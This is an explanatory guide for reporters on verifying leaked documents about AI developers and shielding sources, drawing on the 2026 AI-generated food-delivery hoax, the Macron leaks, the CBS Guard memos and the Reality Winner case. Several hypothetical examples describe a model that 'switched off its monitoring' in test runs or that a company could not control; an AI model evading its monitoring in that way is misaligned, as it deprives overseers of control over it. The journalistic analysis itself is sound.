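The reporter first asks the source for her name, job and dates of employment, and confirms them with something she didn't supply, such as an old conference programme or a former colleague's recollection. If she won't give her name, a lawyer's word or proof of employment can partly make up for it. The check has failed if she offers only things she could have made herself, such as a photo of a badge, and has an excuse whenever he asks for anything else.

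Next the reporter asks the engineer how she got the report. If someone sent it to her, he can ask who else received it, what people said about it the next day and why she still has it. A genuine recipient can answer most of these questions easily, though she may refuse some, while a hoaxer has to invent the answers and remember them. The account fails this test if it changes within a few days or traces the report to an unnamed friend. The friend may exist, but then the engineer is only a go-between, and the reporter has to start again with the friend.

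The reporter asks the source for the original file instead of a screenshot and opens it on a computer with no network connection. He compares its metadata with the date on the cover and checks any digital signature. AI detectors add little. If the report is dated March but the file dates from June, it fails this check. There may be an innocent explanation, because exporting or redacting a document often creates a new file, so he asks the source to explain the date and looks for an earlier version.

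The reporter lists the details he can check, such as names, job titles, dates, models' code names and the number of test runs. Details that match information on the web are weak evidence that the document is genuine, because a forger could have looked them up. A correct detail that was never published, such as the evaluation team's move to another building that month, is much stronger evidence. The clearest sign of a forgery is an impossible detail, such as a manager approving the report three weeks after leaving the company. Genuine documents also contain mistakes, so a wrong job title is only a reason to ask a question.

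The reporter consults experts and former staff fifth because showing them the report can expose the engineer. An outside expert can judge whether the test makes sense, but only someone who has worked at the company can judge whether its staff write reports like this one. The reporter can often learn this from former staff without showing them a page, by asking what such reports usually contain. The report fails this check if the expert finds the formulas meaningless or former staff say the team never produced anything like it. He should ask more than one former employee, since companies change their habits and people who left angry may be too ready to believe the worst.

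The last check, which is the most important and usually the slowest, is to find a second source who knows about the test independently. The reporter has to find this person himself, because a hoaxer could recommend an accomplice. He should ask the person how testing went in the spring. Asking whether they saw a report that the model had failed would give away the answer. The check fails if people who should know about the test have never heard of it, or if three people confirm the story but all heard it from the engineer. The reporter will also have to ask the company for comment, which creates other risks for the engineer.

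### The food-delivery hoax of January 2026

On 2 January 2026 a new Reddit account called Trowaway_whistleblow posted a long confession, supposedly by a software engineer about to leave an unnamed food-delivery company. He accused the company of slowing down ordinary deliveries to make priority orders look fast, and of charging a "regulatory response fee" that paid for lobbying against drivers' unions. His worst accusation was that the company gave drivers a "desperation score". He said a driver who instantly accepted every $3 order would get a high score, and the system would then stop showing them the well-paid orders. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X drew more than 36 million views.

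Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how Casey Newton, the newsletter's founder, tried to verify the post. He sent the poster his Signal details and got a reply nine minutes later. The poster wanted to stay anonymous and complained that most other news organisations had asked for more personal information than he was willing to risk giving. If that was true, other reporters had stopped the hoax at the first check, although a genuine whistleblower who was frightened could have sent the same message.

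Newton answered that he needed to verify the poster's identity. The poster offered and sent a photo of what looked like an Uber Eats employee badge with the name blurred. Newton found it plausible and asked for more evidence. The next morning the poster sent an 18-page report titled "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling", with the date 14 October 2024 and the word "Confidential" on every page. It supposedly came from Uber's "Marketplace Dynamics Group, Behavioral Economics Division".

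The report fooled Newton at first. It was full of charts and formulas and looked like many AI papers he had read, and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense. Most of it described a system for calculating the desperation score, but by the end it had backed up every other accusation in the post, including some unrelated to the score. A long passage covered evading regulators, an odd subject for a technical paper. The report also proposed using data from drivers' Apple Watches to find those in distress, and listening through their phones for crying or arguments so that the system could adjust their pay.

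The poster also tried to hurry Newton by mentioning that other reporters had the report and asking when he would publish. When Newton asked whether any current or former colleague could help him understand it, the poster answered, "Not really."

By then Newton was suspicious enough to test the badge. He uploaded the photo to Google's chatbot Gemini, which can detect SynthID, a watermark that Google adds to images from its own AI tools. Gemini found the watermark and replied that Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of the image. Newton then asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile. The poster wrote "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted his Signal account a few hours later.

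Newton also showed the report to a former engineer at a ride-hailing company, who found mistakes in it. The engineer said that such companies run experiments and write up the findings in narrowly focused documents, and that they don't write down sinister plans to exploit workers and evade regulators.

Newton began with the right check, but overnight he accepted a badge as proof of identity, and a hoaxer can make a badge in seconds. If he had asked for a name and a work history on the first evening, the conversation would probably have ended before the report arrived.

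### How other reporters caught the same hoaxer

The poster also wrote to other newsrooms. The Verge's *That viral Reddit post about food delivery apps was an AI scam* (2026) reports that he sent its journalists an Uber Eats badge too, and they found the same watermark. They also ran the original 586-word post through eight AI tools. Five rated the text as probably AI-generated, two rated it as human, and ChatGPT's answer fell in between.

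The Verge later corrected its article, which had first cited Gemini's written comments on the badge, rather than the watermark, as evidence that it was AI-generated. A watermark search looks for one specific mark, while a chatbot's opinion of a picture is little better than a guess, as Newton also warned. A reporter who types "Is this fake?" into a chatbot may not notice whether the answer is the result of a watermark search or only the chatbot's opinion.

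Hard Reset, another newsletter, got the 18-page report. Its reporter Alex Shultz concluded that the post was AI-generated and meant to defame Uber Eats, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam*. The Verge reports that the poster deleted his Signal account soon after Shultz began pressing him about whether the report was authentic. Newton remembers the account disappearing after he asked for a name. Both can be true, since the poster was dealing with several reporters at once.

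Shultz thought the poster was trying to trick journalists into publishing a libel, while Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter on digital deception, told Newton that he assumed it was a prank. Nobody has identified the poster, so there is little evidence for either explanation.

Jones and Newton also give different accounts of what exposed the poster. Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, credits AI detectors and communications with Uber. In Newton's account, the watermark came late, after the poster had pushed him to publish and failed to suggest a colleague. The text detectors were the weakest evidence, because they contradicted one another and because a genuine engineer might well ask a chatbot to write his post, if only to disguise his style.

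Some readers saw problems without any documents. One questioned whether a software engineer would use library wi-fi to stay hidden, as the poster claimed to be doing, but this was a poor objection because SecureDrop gives sources much the same advice. A better one was that the post's English was far superior to that of the poster's replies to comments. Harry Campbell, who founded The Rideshare Guy, a website for drivers, pointed out that the post's description of priority delivery was verifiably false, according to Restaurant Business' *Dubious Reddit post about food delivery strikes nerve*.

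The post named no company, but DoorDash's chief executive denied it within hours, according to PR Daily's *The Scoop*, and DoorDash later published a five-point rebuttal. A DoorDash executive told Axios that anyone reading about the industry needed to know that the post did not describe DoorDash (*DoorDash responds to AI hoax*, 2026). An Uber executive wrote that he suspected, correctly, that the whole thing was made up.

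Many people believed the post because it fitted what they already knew. Newton mentions DoorDash's past treatment of drivers' tips and Uber's secret system for evading law enforcement. Pixel Envy argues that this history was a reason for more scepticism, since a fake accusation confuses the public about failures that reporters have documented. AI developers have the same problem because outsiders already expect their internal documents to be alarming.

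### Which checks would catch a better forger

This hoaxer was careless, and several of the clues that exposed him depended on that.

| What exposed the hoax | Would it expose a more careful hoaxer? |
|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes in his messages | No, since a chatbot can correct them |
| The watermark in the badge | Probably not, since many fakes have none |
| A report that backed up every accusation | Probably not, since a more modest one would look natural |
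| Pressure to publish | No, since he could simply be patient |
| A former engineer's view of how companies write | Often, if the engineer left recently |
| His name and work history | Usually, since he would have to impersonate a real employee |
| A colleague | Usually, since he would need an accomplice who had worked there |

The clues in the first four rows all come from material the hoaxer produced, so he could have made that material more convincing. To pass the identity check, he would need a past that other people remember. He could use a real employee's name, but the reporter could contact that employee another way, preferably on a personal phone, and ask whether they had been in touch with the reporter.

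Checking for the watermark has a further drawback for reporting on AI. Newton could safely upload a supposed Uber badge to a Google chatbot, but uploading a leaked Google memo would have sent it to the company it came from, perhaps with details that identified the source. Reporters should keep leaked files out of any online AI tool, especially one owned by the accused company.

A former employee's sense of how a company writes is good evidence of what form a real document would take, but poor evidence of what it would contain. Meta's policy on chatbots and children was genuine, ran to some 200 pages and contained things that few outsiders would have expected a company to write down. A reporter might have rejected it by applying the rule of the engineer who read the Uber report, who thought that companies don't write down sinister plans. It is safer to ask former staff how long such a document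 would be, who would have written it and which system it would be stored in.

Genuine sources also refuse to name colleagues, often to protect them. If half of genuine sources refused and practically every hoaxer did (both numbers are invented), a refusal would halve the odds that a tip is genuine, so a 23% chance would fall to about 13%. That is a reason for the reporter to look for a colleague on his own, but dropping the story over it would be a mistake.

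### Fakes among genuine documents

All 18 pages of the Uber report were fake, but a forgery is much harder to catch when most of it is real. *Tainted Leaks*, a 2017 study by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes how hackers tricked the journalist David Satter into giving them access to his personal information. Some of it later appeared online with falsehoods added. John Scott-Railton, one of the researchers, described this method as planting "fakes in a forest of facts", according to the Munk School, where the group was based. The changes made ordinary reporting look like a secret influence operation and discredited particular journalists and critics of the Kremlin. The hackers also altered the time frame and supporting details to fit.

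Suppose someone takes a genuine test report and changes the number of failed runs from "4 of 200" to "40 of 200". The altered report would pass most of the six checks, because the names, job titles and layout are right and a second source can truthfully confirm that such a report exists. A former employee would recognise the style and could easily miss the changed number. The reporter therefore has to separately check the sentence the story depends on, by asking the second source how many runs failed or by finding another recipient with a copy.

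The same problem can affect thousands of documents at once. On Friday 5 May 2017, two days before the final vote in France's presidential election, hackers published a mass of Emmanuel Macron's campaign files. Lawfare's *The Macron Leaks* explains that most came from the email accounts of people around him, including his speechwriter and his party's treasurer. Shortly before a legal ban on campaign coverage began at midnight, the campaign said the leak mixed authentic documents with fakes. The electoral commission asked the media not to comment on the files before the vote, and most outlets complied, according to CSIS's *The Macron Leaks*.

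The hashtag #MacronLeaks was trending worldwide on social media within 24 hours. Media Manipulation Casebook's *#MacronLeaks* argues that those behind the campaign exploited news organisations' slow verification by releasing real and fake material together and copying it quickly.

Mounir Mahjoubi, who ran the digital team for Macron's campaign, later said the leak contained authentic documents, forgeries by the hackers and papers stolen from various companies. He said it also contained false emails that the campaign had written, as emptywheel's *Macron's False Documents* (2017) recounts. His team had filled whole accounts with invented material to make the hackers waste time working out what was real. He wouldn't describe these traps or confirm which documents in the leak were his.

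A reporter therefore couldn't rely on the Macron campaign to separate the real files from the fakes, because the campaign benefited from the confusion. An AI developer could plant decoys too, perhaps to find out who was leaking. An engineer who leaked a decoy in good faith would pass every check on her identity, even though the document was false. A decoy might also contain a beacon, a hidden link that reveals when and where someone opens the file. Emptywheel suspected that the Macron decoys might have contained beacons, but had no evidence. Opening leaked files offline protects against beacons.

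Forgers can also plant corroboration. Two months before the Macron leaks, a fake article about Saudi money for Macron's campaign appeared on a near-perfect copy of a Belgian newspaper's website, at lesoir.info instead of lesoir.be. According to Jeangène Vilmer's *The Macron Leaks Operation*, a French member of parliament shared the article, and more than two hundred people passed on her post within half an hour, before she deleted it. A hurried reporter might have counted the article as a second source.

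The files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein were an easier case. The US Department of Justice released more than 3 million pages of them on 30 January 2026, and AI-generated fakes soon circulated alongside them. The fakes were not in the release, so anyone shown a supposed Epstein document could look for it in the official collection. A leak from an AI developer has no official collection to check against, and the nearest substitute is a second recipient's copy.

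*AI fakes distort claims on Epstein files* (2026), by fact-checkers at the German broadcaster DW, describes fakes that were mostly pictures and videos. One set of images supposedly showed Epstein alive in Israel, but a larger version of one image had street signs in meaningless Hebrew and a Gemini mark in the corner. A video purportedly showing Epstein and Donald Trump at a party with children was an animation of a 1997 photograph with no children in it. The fact-checkers found the photograph with a reverse image search. They checked only some of the most widely shared claims because there were far too many to check them all.

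Some users asked Grok, the chatbot on X, to unblur the faces of alleged victims. Such tools can't recover a hidden face, so they invent one. An AI tool would also invent details if a reporter asked it to sharpen an illegible photograph of a memo or fill in a blacked-out name. The invented name could belong to a real employee who had nothing to do with the memo.

### Forgeries copied from a published original

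A forger who has seen a genuine document can copy much of what makes it convincing. In June 2017, the news site The Intercept published a top-secret US National Security Agency (NSA) report on Russian hacking around the 2016 election. The same week, television presenter Rachel Maddow's tip line received what looked like another NSA document, implicating a member of Trump's campaign.

Her team decided the document was fake. emptywheel's *Maddow's Forgery and Mistaken Timing* (2017) lists the flaws they found, including misspellings, odd spacing and a wrong declassification date. The document also named the campaign official, where the NSA would normally have written something like "US Citizen 1". The Washington Examiner's *Rachel Maddow reveals ‘red hot’ Trump-Russia document likely a fake* reports that current and former officials told Maddow this person would not appear in such a document.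 A more careful forger would have corrected the spelling, but would have needed to know the agency's habits to avoid the mistake with the name.

Two details showed that the forger had worked from The Intercept's document. The fake had the same pattern of printer dots (tiny marks that many colour printers add to a page) and what seemed to be the same crease. Both were specific to one sheet of paper, so a second genuine document would not have shared them.

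Maddow then drew a wrong conclusion from the metadata. The fake's creation time was about three and a half hours before The Intercept published its story, which suggested that the forger had obtained the original before publication and would have left very few suspects. But The Intercept's Glenn Greenwald found that the creation time matched that of his site's own public file to the second, as the Washington Free Beacon reported. A forgery can keep the genuine metadata of the document it was made from, so anyone who downloaded and altered the public file would have ended up with the same creation time. Almost anyone could have made the fake.

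Forgers can also copy documents with no secrets in them. DFRLab's *Online Lies About Spies* describes a forged letter that someone posted on the message board 4chan in June 2017. Another user called it fake within 19 minutes, and in less than an hour users had identified the probable template, a published resignation letter by Robert Hannigan, the former head of Britain's signals intelligence agency. Some found the template by searching for the posted image online, which takes a reporter a minute or two.

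When a newspaper prints a real memo from an AI developer in full, forgers can copy its layout, its tone and the names of a few managers. If a later memo resembles the published one, that is therefore not evidence that it is genuine. A newsroom can test the new memo better by comparing it with pages that no outsider has seen, such as a routine file from the source. It can also withhold one harmless detail of any memo it publishes, such as the format of the reference number, and check later memos for it.

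### When CBS published first

Maddow compared the forgery she was sent to an older case. On 8 September 2004 the CBS programme *60 Minutes Wednesday* reported that President George W. Bush had received favourable treatment in the Texas Air National Guard. The report relied on memos supposedly written by Bush's late former commander, Jerry Killian. Bill Burkett, a retired Guard officer and a critic of Bush, had supplied them.

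Bloggers soon argued that the memos' raised "th" and typeface were wrong for typewriters of the period. CBS defended the story for nearly two weeks, then admitted that it could not prove the memos were authentic and that using them had been a mistake.

TV Technology's *CBS News violated its own principles in Bush guard service story* summarises an outside panel's 224-page report on what had gone wrong. No document examiner had clearly authenticated any of the memos. The programme told viewers that an expert had authenticated them, but he had authenticated only one signature on one memo. Managers had also failed to look into Burkett's background, though much of it was public. The story CBS broadcast had therefore failed at least two of the six checks.

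The panel blamed competitive pressure, a new management team, a "zealous belief" in the story, and deference to a respected producer and the programme's anchor, Dan Rather, according to PBS News Hour's *CBS Ousts Four Executives Over Disputed 60 Minutes Report* (2005). Newton admits that he, too, was keen for a scoop as he was about to return from holiday, and that the document seemed to prove what he already suspected. He stopped pursuing the story because the source couldn't answer his questions.

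The panel also criticised what CBS did after the broadcast. As the doubts became more serious, CBS's defence became "more rigid and emphatic", and it barely tried to find out whether the critics were right. The panel recommended that a separate team investigate any story that is challenged. That seems sensible, because reporters who have spent months with a source are badly placed to judge whether the source has fooled them.

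CBS dismissed the producer, Mary Mapes, and asked three others to resign. Mapes welcomed the panel's finding that she had shown no political bias. She also maintained that her superiors, including CBS News president Andrew Heyward, had decided to broadcast, as Poynter's *Mapes* reports. According to the panel, Heyward had explicitly urged caution.

The panel never declared the memos forged, but CBS could not show that they were genuine, which a newsroom has to be able to do. The A.V. Club's *Rachel Maddow believes someone is using fake Trump scoops* reports Maddow's explanation that the scandal then clouded any discussion of Bush's time in the Guard. Whether he had really received special treatment became secondary. If a newspaper published one forged memo about a developer's safety tests, the next engineer with a real memo would face the same difficulty, and the developer could bring up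 the earlier mistake every time.

### What the checks cost

Newton lost part of a weekend to the food-delivery hoax. Mantzarlis told him that language models let hoaxers send reporters plausible evidence on a scale that wasn't possible before, and that fakes take time away from real leads. He added that Russian influence operations have deliberately wasted journalists' time this way.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the order of the checks matters. Suppose a newsroom gets 100 tips with documents in a month, and five are genuine. Running all six checks takes 20 hours per tip, so checking everything would take 2,000 hours, or about twelve full-time reporters. The first two checks together take half an hour per tip. If 70% of genuine tips and 10% of fakes pass them, 13 tips remain, and the month's work falls to about 300 hours, which two reporters could manage.

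In that example the newsroom also loses three genuine sources every two months, and they are probably people who risk more by giving their names. An engineer on a team of four, or one whose visa depends on her job, has more reason to refuse than someone who has already left, and she may know more.

Reporters can also lose a genuine source by asking for too much. Mark MacGann, the former Uber executive who leaked the Uber Files, first agreed to work with a group of investigative news organisations. One of them sent a journalist to his home, and the journalist expected to leave with all his computers, hard drives, documents and notebooks. MacGann recalled in Nieman Reports' *‘I Felt That I Had to Correct the Record’* that he didn't feel safe, and he took the story to the Guardian. An original hard drive is excellent evidence, but a source who hands over everything at a first meeting can no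 longer control who might be harmed.

A reporter can make a check easier on the engineer without dropping it by explaining which doubt he needs to settle and letting her choose how. She might show him her contract on a video call, have a lawyer confirm her job, or name three people who were at the meeting so that he can approach one of them without mentioning her. If she refuses all of these, he can ask what she would accept. The food-delivery hoaxer broke off contact at this point, but a frightened engineer may well come back after taking a few days to talk to a lawyer.

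Newton drew mostly old rules from the hoax in January 2026. A reporter should always get a second source and should distrust anything that seems too good to be true. He added a newer rule, that people should be most suspicious online when someone is trying to provoke outrage. That rule needs some care when a leak is about an AI developer, because a genuine report that a company released a model it couldn't control would also outrage people. Outrage is a good reason to check a document sooner and more thoroughly, but it is weak evidence about whether the document is real.

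Newton doesn't expect to do better next time, because AI tools are improving quickly. Jones also thinks verification will become much harder, and suggests that the companies building the models will probably have to solve the problem. Reporters who cover those companies can't realistically wait for that solution or depend on it. They will need former employees they can call at short notice, and it takes years to build those contacts.

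Some tips will stay unresolved. If the engineer stops replying and nobody else will talk, the reporter can't publish, but he can store the report securely with a note of what he has checked. A month later, a second engineer who has never heard of the first may describe the same failed test.

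## Seeking the company's confirmation without exposing the source

Before a newspaper publishes a story based on the engineer's test report, the reporter has to ask the developer about it. The developer is usually best able to tell whether the report is real, because it can check the edit history on its server and ask the person named as the author.

Asking is also fair, because a genuine document can mislead. The report might be an early draft, or the team might have fixed the model and repeated the test a week later. In November 2025 Reuters reported, from internal documents, that Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta did not call the documents fake. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", according to the story, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.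 He said the true figure was lower but wouldn't provide it. He also said a cap on how much revenue the anti-scam team could give up was not a hard limit, although a manager had written of "specific revenue guardrails". Because the story included both accounts, readers could judge how much the context changed.

Anything the reporter shows the company can help it find the engineer. A copy of the report is the most revealing, but it may be enough to mention the report's title or ask a question that only a few people could have prompted.

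### How Reuters confirmed Meta's chatbot rules

In 2025, an anonymous Meta employee gave Reuters a policy document titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what staff and contractors should accept from Meta's chatbots when building and training them. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. It permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, false medical information and some racist arguments.

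In early August Reuters sent Meta questions and flagged passages in the document. Stone confirmed that the document was authentic, called the passages about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that Meta had removed them. Other passages Reuters had flagged remained unchanged. Meta did not comment on several examples and declined to provide the updated document. When Reuters published on 14 August, readers therefore had to rely on Meta's account of what the new version contained.

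Reuters also had evidence that didn't depend on Meta's answer. Current and former employees who had worked on Meta's chatbots described pressure from Meta's leadership to make them more engaging. A reporter tested some of the chatbots and found that they routinely flirted with users and claimed to be real people. Those chats couldn't show what the rules said about children, but they would have made it harder for Meta to dismiss the whole document as fabricated.

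It is unclear why Meta confirmed the document so readily. A denial would have been risky, because many people could have contradicted it. In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), the Reuters reporter said that both Meta's staff and the contract workers who trained the models consulted the rules. This wide circulation probably also protected the source.

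Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them but before the story appeared. That was good for children, but it shows why a reporter needs a secure copy before contacting the company. If Reuters had known of the rules only from a conversation, Meta could have deleted the passages and then truthfully replied that its rules did not allow such chats. A newsroom can guard against this by timestamping a hash of its copy before it asks for comment.

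After publication, Senator Josh Hawley told Meta to preserve all relevant records and produce documents for a Senate investigation (Hawley, 2025). Meta also introduced interim limits on teenagers' chats, according to CADE's *Political backlash mounts as Meta revises AI safety policies*. In January 2026, it paused teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide (Diallo, 2026).

### What The Intercept showed the government

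In June 2017, The Intercept published a top-secret report on Russian hacking. Reality Winner, a government contractor in Augusta, Georgia, had printed it on 9 May and mailed it to The Intercept anonymously. Because The Intercept could not question its source, it asked other people whether the report was real.

An FBI agent, Justin Garrick, described what happened next in two court filings, *Criminal Complaint* (Garrick, 2017) and *Application for a Search Warrant* (Garrick, 2017). On 24 May a reporter texted photographs of the pages to a man he knew who worked for a government contractor. The reporter said that the envelope was postmarked Augusta and that he thought the sender worked at a particular site there. The man replied that he thought the documents were fake. On 30 May The Intercept gave a copy of the report to the agency that had written it.

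The agency noticed that the pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out of the building. Its records showed that six people had printed the report. It checked their work computers and found that only Winner had been in email contact with The Intercept. She had written from a personal account in March, apparently to ask for transcripts of a podcast. On 3 June, four days after The Intercept handed over its copy, Winner admitted to Garrick that she had mailed the report.

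The Intercept warned in its *Statement on Justice Department Allegations* (2017) that the FBI's filings contained unproven assertions, including about how the FBI had found Winner. She later accepted a plea agreement (The Intercept, 2018) and went to prison. Her role is therefore not in doubt, but the account of the search still comes from the government. Garrick does not mention the printer dots on the pages, though such dots can record which printer was used and when.

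The identity of the leaked report was probably the agency's most useful clue. If The Intercept had retyped every word, or only quoted the report's number, the agency would still have found six names in its print records. From the creases, the agency knew to look for people who had printed the report as well as those who had read it. The postmark indicated a town. Winner had sent the podcast email weeks before the report existed, so no reporter could have protected her from that clue.

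The Intercept (2020) quotes a Washington Post article which argued that Winner's own mistakes "would likely have sealed her fate" regardless of what the reporter did. That seems right if The Intercept had to tell the agency which report it had. But the agency didn't need to see creased pages to confirm a report it had written, and nobody needed to know about the postmark. After an internal review, The Intercept's editor-in-chief accepted in *First Look to Support Defense of Reality Winner in Espionage Act Prosecution* (2017) that its practices "fell short". The same article argued that checking documents with the institution involved always carries some risk. The Intercept later set up a team for sensitive stories that includes a lawyer and a security specialist.

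The informal check did the most harm for the least benefit. The man at the contractor wrongly judged the report to be fake and then told the agency about the conversation anyway. A reporter who texts a page to a friend at an AI developer or one of its suppliers runs the same risk.

In another case, The Intercept's freedom-of-information requests helped the FBI identify a source. The requests, filed in March 2016, referred to secret FBI documents. According to the Star Tribune's account of unsealed warrant applications, quoted in TheBlaze's *Sessions catches another alleged intelligence leaker* (2018), the FBI matched those references to the computer activity of one of its agents, Terry Albury. Investigators also found that one row of a leaked document had a grey highlight that was missing from the original, and traced the highlight to a copy that Albury had allegedly pasted together and printed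 a month before the requests. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, a court sentenced him to four years in prison. Retyping the document would have removed the highlight, but the FBI could still have used the requests to work out which files to check.

### How a company narrows the field

Most companies' document systems record who opened, downloaded or printed each file, and when. If nine people opened the engineer's test report in the two weeks before the reporter called, and two of them downloaded it, the company has two obvious suspects. The dates help the company much less if the engineer saved the report in March as part of her normal work and the reporter calls in July. A reporter should therefore ask when and how the engineer got her copy before deciding when to contact the company.

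An investigator using such records first has to work out which files to check. OpenAI reportedly built a custom ChatGPT to trace leaks, and it does this automatically. Palazzolo reported on the tool, relying on one source, in *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT* (The Information, February 2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, security staff give the tool a news article, and it suggests internal files or message channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. The Decoder found it unclear whether OpenAI had caught anyone this way. AIWI notes that legal scholars raised questions about the practice under California labour law.

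If the account is accurate, rewording a memo protects its author's colleagues less than it used to. A search for an exact phrase fails once a reporter changes the phrase, but a language model can often recognise the same fact in different words. Using a model this way is cheap enough that a company could check every article, as well as a reporter's emailed questions days before anything is published.

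A list of people with access to a file is weak evidence against any one of them. The source may have heard the fact over lunch, or seen the file on a colleague's screen. If a story combines facts from three sources, perhaps nobody had access to all the facts, and the person who had access to most of them may have told the reporter nothing. A reporter who asks the company about a file that only four people opened therefore puts three people who told him nothing at risk, as well as his source.

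Companies can also give each recipient a slightly different copy, often called a canary trap. Suppose a developer sends a memo to 400 people and varies the wording in ten places, with two options for each. That allows 1,024 versions (2^10), enough to give everyone a unique copy. If a newspaper quotes a sentence containing one of those places, the company can rule out about half the recipients. Quoting a passage with three of them narrows the list to about 50 people, and quoting the full memo narrows it to one.

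Retyping a memo removes differences in spacing or layout but keeps any varied words. Paraphrasing removes most of those words too, but it keeps any number the company has altered, so the newspaper may also print a false one. Comparing the memo with a second recipient's copy would reveal only about half the variations, because the two copies will match by chance in about five of the ten places. Comparing three copies would still miss about a quarter of the variations.

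### Five ways to ask

The reporter can choose how much to reveal when he asks the company for comment, and the newspaper has a similar choice when it publishes. The table covers the case where the newspaper publishes no more than the reporter has shown the company.

| Approach | What the public can still verify | What the source risks |
|---|---|---|
| Show the original | The wording, the context and any signature or file data | Hidden marks, metadata, varied wording and access records |
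| Retype it | The wording, if the company or another recipient confirms it | Varied wording and access records |
| Paraphrase it | The main facts, but not how the company put them | Rare facts, varied numbers and access records |
| Quote only widely shared passages | Those passages, which many employees can confirm | Little, if the passages really were widely shared |
| Ask about facts without mentioning a document | Whether the facts are true, if anyone confirms them | Usually the least, unless few people knew the facts |

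Showing the company the original makes it hardest for the company to avoid a clear answer. This suits a document like Meta's rules better than a report that six people printed. The engineer should agree first, ideally after her lawyer has looked at the file, because the reporter can't take the file back once the company has a copy.

If the company receives a retyped version of the document, it can search its servers for the text, but it can also say, perhaps truthfully, that it can't authenticate a typed page. Readers can't check a signature or a hash against retyped text, so they depend on someone who has examined the original.

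When paraphrasing, the reporter should round numbers that the story doesn't need exactly. "The model switched off its monitoring in about 2% of test runs" is safer than "4 of 200", though if only one test ever produced such a result, the rounded figure still identifies the report. The company can also claim that the reporter misunderstood the original sentence, and readers can't check because they haven't seen it.

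Quoting only widely shared passages works well if the main evidence is in a staff handbook or an email to the whole company. The reporter has to find out how widely the company shared the text, because a source may believe that everyone got a memo that went only to her department. If the story also needs a passage that few people saw, a newspaper can sometimes quote the shared text to show what the policy was and paraphrase the restricted part.

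A reporter can avoid mentioning the document by asking only about facts. For example, the reporter might ask how many days the safety tests lasted and whether the model failed any of them before release. The company's answers can corroborate or correct the facts, but they can also be technically true and misleading. The company might say "the model passed all required tests" about a model that passed on its third attempt. If the newspaper then quotes from a document it never mentioned to the company, the company can fairly object that it had no chance to explain the document.

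The reporter can usually start by asking the company about facts, and reveal more only if its answers leave an important doubt. By publication, the company should know every serious allegation and have had time to answer it, but it need not know how the newspaper learned of them. Winner's case suggests extra caution when even the reporter doesn't know who the source is, because he can't ask her which details would identify her. He should then assume that very few people had the document.

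### What readers lose when the original stays hidden

Readers who can see the whole document can check whether the newspaper quoted it fairly. Stone complained that the documents in Reuters' story about scam ads gave "a selective view", and a reader who has seen only excerpts can't tell whether he was right. Outside experts could also examine the method behind a failed safety test and might find a mistake the reporter missed. But a published original may contain marks that identify the source, and forgers can use it as a template. According to emptywheel, someone apparently used the report Winner leaked as a template.

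As a compromise, an independent expert or a second newsroom can examine the original and publish what they checked. Readers still have to trust the examiner, but they no longer depend on the newspaper alone. Each extra person who sees the file adds some risk for the source, so one or two careful examiners are better than ten.

Investigators can still seize an original that a newsroom keeps out of print. In January 2026 federal agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, and seized her devices while investigating whether a government contractor had leaked classified information. The government says she is not a target. Freedom of the Press Foundation filed a complaint against the prosecutor, arguing that he hadn't told the judge about a law that limits searches for journalists' materials. An AI developer can't search a reporter's home, but it may be able to demand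 records through a lawsuit. Before any such demand arrives, a newsroom should get legal advice about whether it can destroy the envelope, the first message or the source's name in its notes once it no longer needs them.

### What the company may fairly protect

A developer can have good reasons to object to publication even when the document is real. A safety report may describe training methods that competitors would like to copy. It may include the exact prompts that got past a model's safeguards, or explain how the company protects its model weights. It may also contain customers' conversations and the names of junior staff who had no say in releasing the model.

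The security concern has a real basis. Slashdot's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets* summarises a New York Times report that a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and stole details about the company's technology. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* recounts a November 2026 Reuters report in which five sources described concerns about access to OpenAI's code, research documents and internal tools. OpenAI answered that it keeps sensitive systems protected. Tighter access controls and better logs would address those insiders' worries, but would also make it easier to trace the next insider who speaks to a reporter. A company's security claims can also be disputed. OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it dismissed in 2026 had broken its rules on sensitive information (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026), while they accused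 it of putting corporate interests before safety.

A newspaper can usually respect these interests without giving up the story. It can report that a model failed a test and leave out the prompts that made it fail. It can remove customers' data and the names of people who made no important decisions. The reporter can ask the company which passages would cause harm, and why. The company has an interest in exaggerating the harm, so an outside security expert can help the editor judge its answer. A company that asks the newspaper to withhold a particular passage comes close to confirming that the document is real, so a cautious press office will answer only on the assumption that the document might be real.

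The company needs enough time to reply accurately. A press officer may be able to confirm a short email in an hour, but finding out who approved a 200-page policy could take several days. If people are in immediate danger, the newspaper may have to set a shorter deadline and print the company's fuller answer later.

A developer could also make confirmation safer by letting a small legal team check documents for the press without passing them to the security staff who look for leakers. This would help an honest company, because reporters would show it more documents and it could expose forgeries sooner. But reporters can't confirm that the legal team keeps the documents to itself, so they should send only what they would be willing to let the security staff read.

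## What whistleblower law protects

Sources take most of their precautions because the company can punish them. If the law reliably prevented that, an engineer with a worrying test report could put her name to it. Reporters and regulators could then question her, and she could testify under oath and answer the company's lawyers. A hoaxer can forge the report in minutes, but would find it very hard to answer all those questions without having worked at the company.

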